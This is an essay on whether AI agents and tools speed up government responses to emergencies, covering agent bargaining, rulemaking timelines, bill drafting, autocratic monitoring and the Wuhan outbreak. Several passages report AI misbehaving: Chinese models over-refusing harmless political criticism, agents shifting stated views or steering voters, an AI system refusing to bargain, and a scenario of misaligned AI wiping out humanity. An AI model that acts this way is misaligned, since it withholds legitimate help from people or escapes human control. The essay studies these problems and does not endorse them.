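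One stubborn resident could still block a deal that needs everyone. Krier suggests a bargaining club for homeowners who face a developer. Each privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. He says honesty is then the best strategy, because asking for too much can kill the deal without increasing anyone's payment. That doesn't quite work if all the owners have to agree. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the common price must be at least $30,000. The third owner's figure therefore sets the price, and by entering $35,000 she may well get $35,000.

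Krier proposes further remedies for absurd demands. An owner who values her house at $10 million to stop a project would have to pay tax on $10 million, and a group that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. These could work, but an owner who wants to hold out has no reason to volunteer for either, so somebody with authority over her has to impose them.

Critics of the idea think it needs much more shared authority than that. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) calls it a fantasy that personal agents could replace shared formal rules with millions or billions of two-party negotiations. He says that Nick Caputo, who studies law and AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, also rejects this idea. A shared rule saves people from negotiating and means the same thing to everyone. If 20 evaluators each negotiated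 a definition of "dangerous capability" with five developers, there could be 100 definitions, and evaluators would learn very little from one another's warnings.

Krier partly answers this objection in his essay. He wants a hybrid in which the state still defines property rights, enforces contracts and prohibits crimes, and agents bargain within those limits. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. He also says that bargaining can't settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and he leaves that question to democratic politics. So he and Broughel are closer than the word "fantasy" suggests. But he wants changing prices to replace many everyday rules, such as noise limits and parking restrictions, and the objection is strongest there.

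Ostrom's work suggests how central and local authority can fit together. Farmers in eastern Spain have shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years. As Cosmos Institute recounts, local associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. The tribunal does a job the local groups couldn't have done by mutual agreement, without having to manage every canal. For AI, the article recommends leaving most questions about use to professional bodies, but having states coordinate on the security of the most advanced models and on thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

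It is unclear who would fill the tribunal's role among AI agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, too, the outcome depends largely on whether agents operate within or across platforms. The 10,000 residents can't form an instant coalition if their agents belong to rival companies that won't connect them.

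Those companies may have good reasons to refuse. In *Agents vs ecommerce*, Doctorow (2026) criticises plans that begin with everyone else giving up their advantages, and applies the point to AI agents and online shops. A developer with an embarrassing safety problem would have at least as much reason as a shop to keep out a watchdog's agent.

Enforcement may be difficult even when the agents do connect. The legal scholar Eric Alston considers harms that arise when many individually harmless agents interact at machine speed, where there may be nobody to sue (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, 2026). He proposes automated penalties arranged in advance, which some institution would again have to write and run. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see the same speed as both an opportunity for coordination on a new scale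 and a source of systemic economic risk.

Krier expects agents to start with office thermostats and household chores and to take on larger conflicts as people come to trust them. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment along these lines, in which participants' agents suggest dinners and negotiate community decisions. Krier doesn't claim that bargaining can handle catastrophes. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and Krier leaves it to the state to stop such people. His proposal therefore helps dispersed actors with ordinary coordination and with the parts of an AI emergency that can be settled by bargaining, such as which companies bear the cost of a joint pause. It helps much less against a developer or an AI system that refuses to bargain.

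The argument also relies on the state staying strong enough to enforce the deals. Bullock and colleagues, including Krier, warn that advanced AI could produce either an overbearing state or one that loses its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI. If the state lost its legitimacy, the agents might reach deals faster than before, but nobody could enforce them.

### Hall's three layers

The political economist Andy Hall sets out a broader plan in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He uses the term to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see what is going on and act on it. He divides the work into an information layer, a representation layer and a governance layer.

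The information layer helps voters and officials understand problems sooner. The representation layer gives each citizen an automated delegate that follows city council and school board meetings, flags decisions that affect her and files comments with government agencies. The gain would come mainly from problems nobody watches now, because hardly anybody follows most local meetings. Adding a 21st watcher to a network of 20 would raise the alarm only a couple of hours sooner.

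Hall's own research suggests that such delegates are not yet reliable. His group found that AI models steered left-wing Japanese voters to the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few newspapers. A million voters with separate delegates would all have received the same bad advice, so they wouldn't have been a million independent watchers. In other tests, agents changed their stated political views after repetitive work, and small changes in wording reversed their recommendations on shareholder votes. Hall also asks what happens when a citizen tells her agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it.

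The governance layer is supposed to deal with that last problem by putting binding limits on AI companies. Hall thinks the companies' published principles don't bind them, because each company interprets its own document and can rewrite it at any time. Since then, events have mostly moved away from binding limits. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

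In one of his experiments, Hall gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single capable one. Newer agents may well do better, but easier drafting evidently doesn't guarantee quick agreement, and it can give the parties more to argue about.

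Hall recognises that the system would lose its speed if a human had to approve every decision. He would keep human approval for the most important decisions, such as deploying a powerful new model, and relax it elsewhere. That seems sensible, but the decisions that matter most for dangerous AI would still have to wait for human approval.

His most useful suggestion for emergencies may be a conditional promise: a company would accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work if its competitors did the same. Getting every competitor to agree could take years, but they would do this before an emergency, so the reviewers could then act without asking them all again.

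### Defences built in advance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would do even more of the work in advance. He made his case in a July 2025 reply to AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo (2025) quotes and answers the reply's main passages in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He also prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the public.

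Armour has a large advantage in response time. An air filter can remove a pathogen without anyone having to meet first, and each building's owner can install one without asking the neighbours. If 15 out of 20 owners do so, their buildings are protected even if the other five do nothing. Making and installing the filters is the slow part, and it has to happen before the emergency. Buterin thinks AI would speed that up too. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

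Shielding people doesn't work for every danger. Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, agrees that it is preferable where it works, but observes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He also fears that a friendly second-strongest AI would be too far behind to help.

Buterin's argument works only if the second-strongest AI is trustworthy when the strongest isn't. In a comment on the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski doubts that more developers would ensure this. He writes that even with hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies, all would train with similar methods on similar data, so the model meant to build the defences could share the faults of the one people needed defending from.

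## The case that incentives and required approvals set the pace

Buterin's air filters could work on the first day of an emergency because nobody would have to approve them that day. Most government decisions need approval, and the officials making them may gain little by finishing early. If approvals and weak incentives are the main causes of delay, AI will speed up both central authorities and pluralist networks much less than one would expect from how fast it reads and writes.

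### Caputo's case and Broughel's answer

Caputo and Broughel argued about this in the online magazine Pax Machina in 2026. Caputo had defined bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and expected AI to improve those functions. An agency that notices more and reasons better should presumably also respond sooner, though speed is not either man's main concern.

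*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) starts from Simon's observation that people can think through only so much. It argues that as agencies took on harder technical problems, judges, legislators and citizens could no longer tell whether a decision was right. They instead checked whether the agency had followed procedure by keeping a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Agencies then learned to write with judicial review in mind. A recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement".

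Caputo wants to restore scrutability, his term for how easily outsiders can understand a decision and tell who is responsible for it. An agency's chatbot could explain a proposed rule and cite the documents behind it. Software could also group comments by the objection they raise, so that staff answer each objection once. This could save a lot of work, since reading 700,000 comments at a minute each takes about 11,700 hours, or nearly six years of one person's working time.

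Broughel replies that Caputo describes what agencies could produce with AI but not what officials want to produce. In his view, the procedures the public sees are largely formalities, and officials mostly settle decisions elsewhere. AI would then help an agency write a more convincing justification for a choice it had already made, which he calls "scrutability theater". The 200-page preamble shows how this might happen. Agencies write at such length because a court can strike down a rule if they ignored a significant comment. If AI makes 400 pages as easy to write as 200, agencies will still fear losing in court and may write 400.

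An official who gets no credit for an early decision, but gets blamed for a bad one, will probably spend any time that AI saves on more documentation. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes a similar habit in government software. Federal security law lets teams choose the controls that suit their system, but in practice they may have to implement and verify all 300 controls, which can add months or years. Even a simple static website needs sign-off at several levels. Many of a central authority's veto points are therefore internal, and some exist because officials are cautious.

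In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives but thinks AI might create them, because courts, Congress and the public can use it too. A congressional aide could ask which assumption drives a cost estimate and how the result changes under a different one. An agency that expected such questions would have less to gain from analysis done for show. Caputo grants that legal reforms are probably necessary, and he acknowledges in his article that AI can't make legislators supervise an agency if they prefer to blame it.

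Congress already has AI tools. According to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026), House administrators have conditionally approved products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senate staff can choose among three. But the uses described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) are mostly lookups, such as finding a town's TV stations before a public meeting or checking where private equity firms were buying houses. These lookups save aides time but put no pressure on agencies.

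Broughel seems right that better tools won't change what officials want, and Caputo seems right that better-equipped overseers might. But the overseers with the strongest motives to examine a decision are usually its opponents. A company that wants to stop a rule has good reason to search the record for mistakes, while a busy legislator has little reason to confirm that the agency did well. AI oversight could improve decisions and still delay them, because overseers will use it to find objections that the agency has to answer.

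### Comments that cost nothing to write

Broughel's main example is notice-and-comment rulemaking, the process agencies use to issue most federal regulations in the US. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the agency has to consider the comments before it issues the final rule. He cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which almost all of the 52 program offices surveyed said that comments had led to at least some substantive change.

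Comments were useful to officials partly because companies had to pay experts or lawyers to write good ones. Officials could infer from a detailed comment that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful. AI can give anybody's comment the same polish. Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

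Suppose 50 people know something important about a proposed rule, and a serious comment costs $5,000. All 50 file, along with 10 people who know nothing new, so five out of six comments contain something new. Then AI cuts the cost to $5, and 5,000 uninformed people file comments that look just as expert. Now only one comment in 101 contains anything new. Officials start skimming, and the people who used to spend $5,000 on measurements and analysis find that nobody notices the difference. Once they stop doing that work, the agency learns less, even though it has many more comments to read.

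Agencies received floods of comments before generative AI existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. AI makes each fake more plausible. Broughel also cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's finding that rich companies bury agencies in technical material, which makes it more expensive for everyone else to take part. AI extends this tactic to people with less money.

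Caputo's grouping software would deal with part of this. It could count a million copies of a form letter as a sign of public feeling without treating them as a million pieces of evidence, and it could flag near-duplicates from one sender. It would help less with 5,000 comments that each make a different plausible claim. An AI system can check a claim against published data, but a comment is most valuable when it reports something the agency can't look up, such as how often a safeguard failed inside a company. To make such reports credible again, an agency might have to ask for the underlying data or a signed statement, which would bring back some of the work that AI had removed.

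The same thing could happen to warnings about dangerous AI. If a regulator receives thousands of well-written warnings a week, a researcher who has found a real danger has to wait for somebody to notice theirs. Making warnings easier to write would then slow down both the network's detection and the centre's analysis.

### A federal rule in 30 days

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. A presenter told more than 100 employees that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that producing a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should get from idea to White House review in 30 days. Writing and revising a complex regulation normally takes months and sometimes years.

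In the demonstration, Gemini took a topic and produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Zerzan wanted rules that were "good enough". A current model would presumably include that text, so its absence is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix with a better model. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

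A finished draft still has to go through several more steps:

- The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules both as proposals and in final form. Executive Order 12866, which governs these reviews, allows 90 days for each and permits extensions.
- The public comments on the proposal. The same order recommends at least 60 days in most cases.
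- The agency considers the comments and writes a final rule with its reasons.
- The final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.
- Opponents can sue, and a lawsuit has no fixed length.

Here is how the 30-day target would affect an ordinary rule, assuming that the agency took six months to write the proposal and another six to write the final version, and that AI would shorten both stages equally. The other figures are the periods in the list, without extensions or lawsuits.

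| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proposal | 180 | 30 |
| White House review | 90 | 90 |
| Public comment | 60 | 60 |
| Reading comments and writing the final rule | 180 | 30 |
| Second White House review | 90 | 90 |
| Wait before taking effect | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 630 | 330 |

Writing takes up 360 of the 630 days, or 57%, and becomes six times faster. Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.43 + 0.57/6), or about 1.9. Even if Gemini wrote both documents instantly, the rule would take 270 days, 60 fewer than the department's target. Halving the two White House reviews would save more, at 90 days.

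So the plan could still save ten months on this rule, which is a large gain even though required approvals limit it.

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, doubts that the writing stages can shrink that much. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), he points out that agencies must consider the relevant factors and respond to comments. Opponents could argue that an agency fails to do so if it only proofreads what a model wrote, although no court had tested that argument when he wrote. Checking might then take staff about as long as the whole job used to. If each writing stage fell only to 120 days, the rule would take 510 days, a speed-up of 1.2.

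Courts can also set aside a rule whose reasoning contains serious errors. Suppose a lawsuit suspends the rule for a year, the agency loses, and it needs another 330 days to write a replacement. The defeat delays the rule by 695 days, while AI saved 300. If the rule would otherwise have been safe in court, AI would have to create a 43% risk of defeat before the expected delay cancelled the time saved. That risk seems high for a rule that competent lawyers have checked, but perhaps not for one rushed out under a "good enough" standard. The average matters less in an emergency, because a single defeat could leave no rule in place while it was needed.

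By January the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but hadn't published it. Reports from later in the year are more about using AI to process public comments than to draft rules. According to a Bloomberg article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the department uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and tone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. Former officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, because an agency has to explain its reasoning and can't fully explain the model's.

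### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

Legislatures also have a reviewer problem. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel turns US House members' ideas into legal text. Its head reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024. The office had 68 attorneys by 2024, so each prepared about 1.5 documents per working day.

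*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Politico article by Owen Dahlkamp, who interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. A person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves.

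If that is typical, AI has slowed this step. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a bill and twelve to repair an AI draft. The aide who sent the draft saved a day of work but added two hours to the lawyer's work. The lawyer's s in the speed-up formula would be below 1.

But the claim comes from one anonymous adviser, and nobody in the article timed the work. The office was already under strain before the reports about AI. In early 2025 Burke told a House subcommittee that requests in the first 60 days of the new Congress had risen 72% compared with the previous one, from 3,271 to 5,623, and he didn't attribute the rise to AI. The office hired more lawyers, but the experienced ones had to train them, which Burke called a "training bottleneck". In testimony from March 2026 that Stan cites, Burke said the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of them with less than ten years' service.

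Some of the errors are hard to spot because the text looks finished. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave Politico the example of whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with the practice of Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, who questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote anything. An AI draft usually arrives without that conversation, so the lawyers have to work out afterwards what the sponsor wanted. The blog post suggests using AI during the conversation to raise such questions early. A current model could probably do that well, so the reported delays would come largely from how people use it.

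The office also handles some requests faster through a "formatting only" track, which it created for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. An AI-written bill can now reach the House floor for introduction without any of the 78 attorneys checking its substance. This saves the office time because the legal check happens later or not at all.

Faster drafting would do little to speed up American lawmaking. Members introduced only 10,564 of the 30,494 bills that the office prepared in the 118th Congress, and fewer than 300 became law. Bills usually fail because too few people agree to them, and another thousand bills would compete for the same committee meetings and votes.

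### What civil servants have saved so far

Britain's Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial from the same months and found no good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

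Both trials used assistants far weaker than today's agents, so their estimates of time saved are out of date. The gap between the two results may last longer. If the committee still meets on Thursday, an official who finishes a briefing 26 minutes early hasn't sped up the decision. Measuring response time would require following a decision from start to finish, which a survey of users can't do.

The United States went further in 2025 with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team. A leaked DOGE presentation proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. Yet by September, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), there had been little in savings and few successful examples of automation. DOGE had strong political backing and leaders who wanted speed, so its disappointing first months suggest that pressure from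 the top doesn't by itself change how an agency works. However, its AI tools were weaker than today's, and large staff cuts make it hard to judge what AI contributed.

AI should speed up some kinds of government work much more than others. Caputo expects it to help most with high-volume decisions under fairly definite rules, such as whether a disability claimant meets the criteria. It should help somewhat with technical rules, where the evidence is complicated. It can't settle choices between competing values, such as privacy and security, because those need democratic approval. An order to shut down a widely used AI model would involve both a technical question about how dangerous the model is and a value judgement about how much disruption to accept. AI could help answer the technical question faster, but people might still argue about the disruption for weeks.

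### Governments with fewer veto points

A government that needs fewer approvals should get more out of the same tools. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a new cabinet office that would use AI to help write and amend laws, and the government expected lawmaking to become 70% faster. The UAE's cabinet drafts federal laws, and its parliament has an advisory role. The 70% figure was a forecast, but if it means 70% less time, an American agency could hardly promise the same. By Amdahl's law, a process can be cut by 70% only if its fixed steps take up less than 30% of the time. In the example of the federal rule, reviews and waiting periods take up 43%.

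Suppose another government spends as long writing the same rule, 180 days on the proposal and 180 on the final text, but needs only 30 days for a minister's approval and 30 for publication. Without AI, the rule takes 420 days. If AI shortens each writing stage to 30 days, it takes 120. AI makes the process 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times for the American agency.

However, both governments save exactly 300 days, so the one with fewer veto points is still 210 days ahead. Which of them benefits more again depends on how long they have to respond. If a very urgent problem allows only 200 days, AI lets only the government with fewer veto points respond in time. If a slower problem allows 500 days, that government would have met the deadline without AI, and the tools help the other one meet it too.

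This comparison assumes that a government with few formal veto points decides promptly, but one veto point can be slower than several if every decision has to pass through it. Officials who fear punishment may refer everything to the leader, whose time then becomes the bottleneck. If the leader is busy 80% of the time and AI increases the number of proposals needing the leader's decision by 15%, the leader will be busy 92% of the time. By Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing formula, the average wait then almost triples.

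Broughel's argument about incentives also applies to such governments, perhaps more strongly. Their officials save time because they don't need 200 pages to satisfy a court, but nobody outside the government can make them fix a bad rule. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it, including leaders intent on centralization. AI would help a ruler act sooner, whether the goal is to stop a dangerous model or to keep it running for the military.

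AI could also shorten the approvals themselves. A White House reviewer spends part of the 90 days reading and part of it waiting or arguing with other officials. If reading takes half the time and AI makes it six times faster, each review takes about 53 days, and the American rule takes 255 days instead of 330. For speed, this is the most useful form of Caputo's reply, because it gives AI to the people who approve decisions as well as the people who draft them. But Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes how people who work with highly automated systems get worse at noticing errors, and how their oversight can become "procedural theater". Some of the time saved would then come from nobody really checking the decisions.

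Laws can change the number of veto points far more than software can. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which gives the president control over more of the executive branch. Two years earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law, which makes judges a more serious obstacle. A presidential order requires the White House reviews, so a president can shorten or waive them, but statutes require public comment and allow lawsuits.

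Those statutes already contain an exception for emergencies. An agency that can show "good cause" may skip the comment period and put a rule into effect at once, though a court can later decide that the cause wasn't good enough. In the example, the agency would write one document in 30 days and wait up to 90 for the White House, so the rule could take 120 days, the same as the ordinary process in the government with few veto points. That government could hurry too, perhaps finishing in 60 days if it wrote a single text and published it as soon as the minister approved. Its lead would then be 60 days instead of 210.

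## Whether AI monitoring gives central authorities accurate information

The government with few veto points has a 60-day lead only if both governments learn of the emergency at the same time. If local officials hide the emergency from the faster government for two months, it loses the whole lead before it starts writing the rule.

Autocrats are especially likely to hear bad news late. Officials whose promotions depend on good figures have a reason to falsify them, and citizens who could be punished for their opinions have a reason to keep quiet. This autocrat's information problem differs from the one Hayek described, in which central planners lack local knowledge because it is hard to communicate. Under an autocrat, people could share what they know but choose not to.

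Authoritarian rulers know they have trouble finding out what the public thinks. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), their governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, so that they can learn what the public thinks without letting the public learn it too. They may leave some criticism alone for the same reason, since a central government can learn from an angry post about a corrupt mayor. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that China's censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that could help people organise, such as those giving the time and place of a protest.

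### What a model learns from bad data

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn dictatorships' wish to gather all information in one place from an old weakness into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), arguing that machine learning can't repair data that people have falsified for political reasons and may strengthen a regime's existing illusions.

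The errors can also grow. Suppose a regulator oversees two AI laboratories, each with ten safety incidents a year. The first reports eight and the second reports two. A model trained on these reports rates the first as four times as dangerous, so the regulator sends it four-fifths of the inspectors. They find more incidents there because more of them are looking, and the next year's data make the second laboratory look even safer.

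Democratic governments make this kind of mistake too, and the 2022 essay argued that machine learning was also damaging public debate and elections, their main sources of feedback. But a journalist or an employee of the second laboratory has a better chance of exposing the error in an open society, because more people can safely say that the model is wrong than in an autocracy. Farrell later called the essay's arguments plausible but said he wouldn't have staked his life on them.

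Farrell recounts a study by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, of how well an AI censor can learn from people who already censor themselves. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Training on more Weibo posts hardly improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors, so the language keeps changing while repression leaves fewer useful examples to learn from.

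Censored text can also change what a model learns about politics. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one set of word embeddings on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets linked very different adjectives to concepts such as democracy and collective action.

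These studies are mostly about censorship, though, and a ruler whose software misses coded insults may still hear promptly about a chemical spill. The remedy that worked in Yang's test is also fairly easy to get, since developers now train language models on text from around the world. That training should help a model recognise what an angry citizen might write, but it doesn't reveal what a particular silent citizen thinks or which laboratory has left an incident out of its report.

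Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, rates AI's usefulness to autocrats more highly and lists help with disloyal subordinates among its advantages. A ruler who watches a square through cameras depends less on police officers to report on it. This seems right for events that a camera can record.

Even with accurate data, a ruler has to choose between more false alarms and more missed warnings, which Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If a million messages contain 100 genuine warnings, a sensitive system might catch 90 of them but also flag 1% of the harmless messages. Officials would then have about 10,100 alerts to check, fewer than 1% of them genuine. A stricter system that catches 50 warnings and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless messages would reduce the alerts to about 1,050, but officials would never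 see half of the warnings. Lian argues that neither more data nor better engineering will remove this trade-off. However, better models can reduce both kinds of error, and democratic regulators also have to choose a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested ten language models and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The Chinese models refused more often when the request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. But they also refused some criticism that gave nobody a way to organise, which is the kind a government can learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have an incentive to make their models refuse too much, because letting forbidden content through risks trouble with the authorities.

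Some people who ask a chatbot to help them write a complaint to Beijing may give up if it refuses, and Beijing will then learn less than before. A ministry could presumably avoid part of this problem by reading petitions with a version of the model that lacks these refusals, since the models could distinguish criticism from organising even when they refused both. The experiments cover how models respond to requests, not how officials use the models. They also can't separate the effect of Chinese regulation from that of the developers' other choices.

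### Sensors that bypass local officials

The best evidence that technology can bypass dishonest subordinates comes from air pollution in China. City environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. City leaders had a reason to want lower readings because their promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it the readings in real time and published them every hour. It required 74 cities to join by the start of 2013 and another 116 by the start of 2014.

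Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with a total of 654 stations. The stations kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, so honest reporting should have produced similar figures just before and just after the switch. Instead, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air probably hadn't changed. If the new figures were right, the bureaus had been reporting only about two-thirds of the pollution.

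The researchers could also estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. They found statistically significant under-reporting in 33, and in 12 of those the gap was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, although the government was also publicising air pollution at the time.

This is strong evidence, because few other causes would make the readings jump on different dates in different cities while the satellites recorded nothing unusual. The technology was automatic reporting rather than AI, but AI can extend it. The new system raised an alert when readings from nearby stations conflicted, and Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on satellite, weather and later pollution data to correct the old figures. AI could run checks like these on thousands of indicators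 at once.

The US embassy in Beijing helped to start the reform. In 2008 it began posting hourly readings on Twitter for PM2.5, a finer kind of particle. The readings were typically higher than the official statistics, and people began to doubt the government's figures. The government eventually built a national network that covered far more places than the embassy and a few consulates could, but it might have done so later without their readings.

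Some local officials soon began distorting the sensors' readings by having water sprayed nearby, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms in 2016, which it chose and paid itself. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then gave more of their other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that this firm had won one of these other contracts rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

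After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell but the satellite readings didn't. Regulators also acted less often against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. The satellites remained useful because mayors couldn't influence their readings. A central authority that relies on automatic monitoring therefore needs several sources that aren't all open to the same official's influence, which gives it some of the independent monitoring that a pluralist network already has.

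### The Wuhan outbreak

China's disease-reporting network was supposed to bypass local officials too. After the SARS epidemic, which local leaders had been reluctant to report, the government launched an online system in 2004 that let hospitals send cases straight to Beijing. A former deputy director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, said that the system cost 730 million yuan and that nobody used it for the new disease in December 2019.

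The system did work for some other outbreaks. In November 2019, China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. The dates below come mainly from that report and from Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | A patient arrives at Wuhan Central Hospital with a high fever that doesn't respond to drugs. |
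| 27 December | A genomics company phones the hospital to say that another patient has a new coronavirus. A doctor at a different hospital reports a cluster of pneumonia cases. |
| 30 December | Local disease offices have counted 25 cases. Internal notices leak online, and doctors warn colleagues in private chats. The head of China CDC learns of the outbreak from social media. |
| 31 December | Experts from Beijing reach Wuhan, and the city makes its first public announcement. |
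| 1 January 2020 | A provincial health official orders a genomics company to stop testing and destroy its samples. |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids institutions to publish anything about the disease. The first cases finally enter the reporting system. |
| 5 January | A team in Shanghai has identified the virus, and it warns the Commission. |
| 9 January | The authorities announce that a new coronavirus is the cause. |
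| 11 January | The Shanghai team publishes the genome. |
| 19 January | Visiting experts finish their assessment and tell senior officials that the situation is grim. |
| 20 January | The respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirms on television that the virus spreads from person to person. |
| 23 January | The lockdown of Wuhan begins. |

The head of China CDC learned of the outbreak two weeks after the first patient in the table and three days after the genomics company's phone call. Another three weeks passed before anyone in authority told the public that the disease was spreading from person to person, so the longer delay came after Beijing knew something was wrong.

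From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission counted only patients linked to the seafood market or to another patient with such a link. This excluded many patients whose cases would have shown how widely the virus was spreading. An AI model trained on the official list would have attributed nearly every case to the market.

But officials also had plenty of evidence. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, writes that by the turn of the year they had several genome sequences and the results of clinical investigations. In his account, officials and experts gave too much weight to the market and too little to the possibility of human transmission. The national commission imposed the ban on publishing, so the centre was itself restricting information. Echowall points out that China CDC could analyse data but had no authority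 to warn the public. A faster reporting system would have saved days in December but done little about these other problems.

The NZ Herald report mentions a study estimating that acting a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two-thirds. Another study it mentions found that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases.

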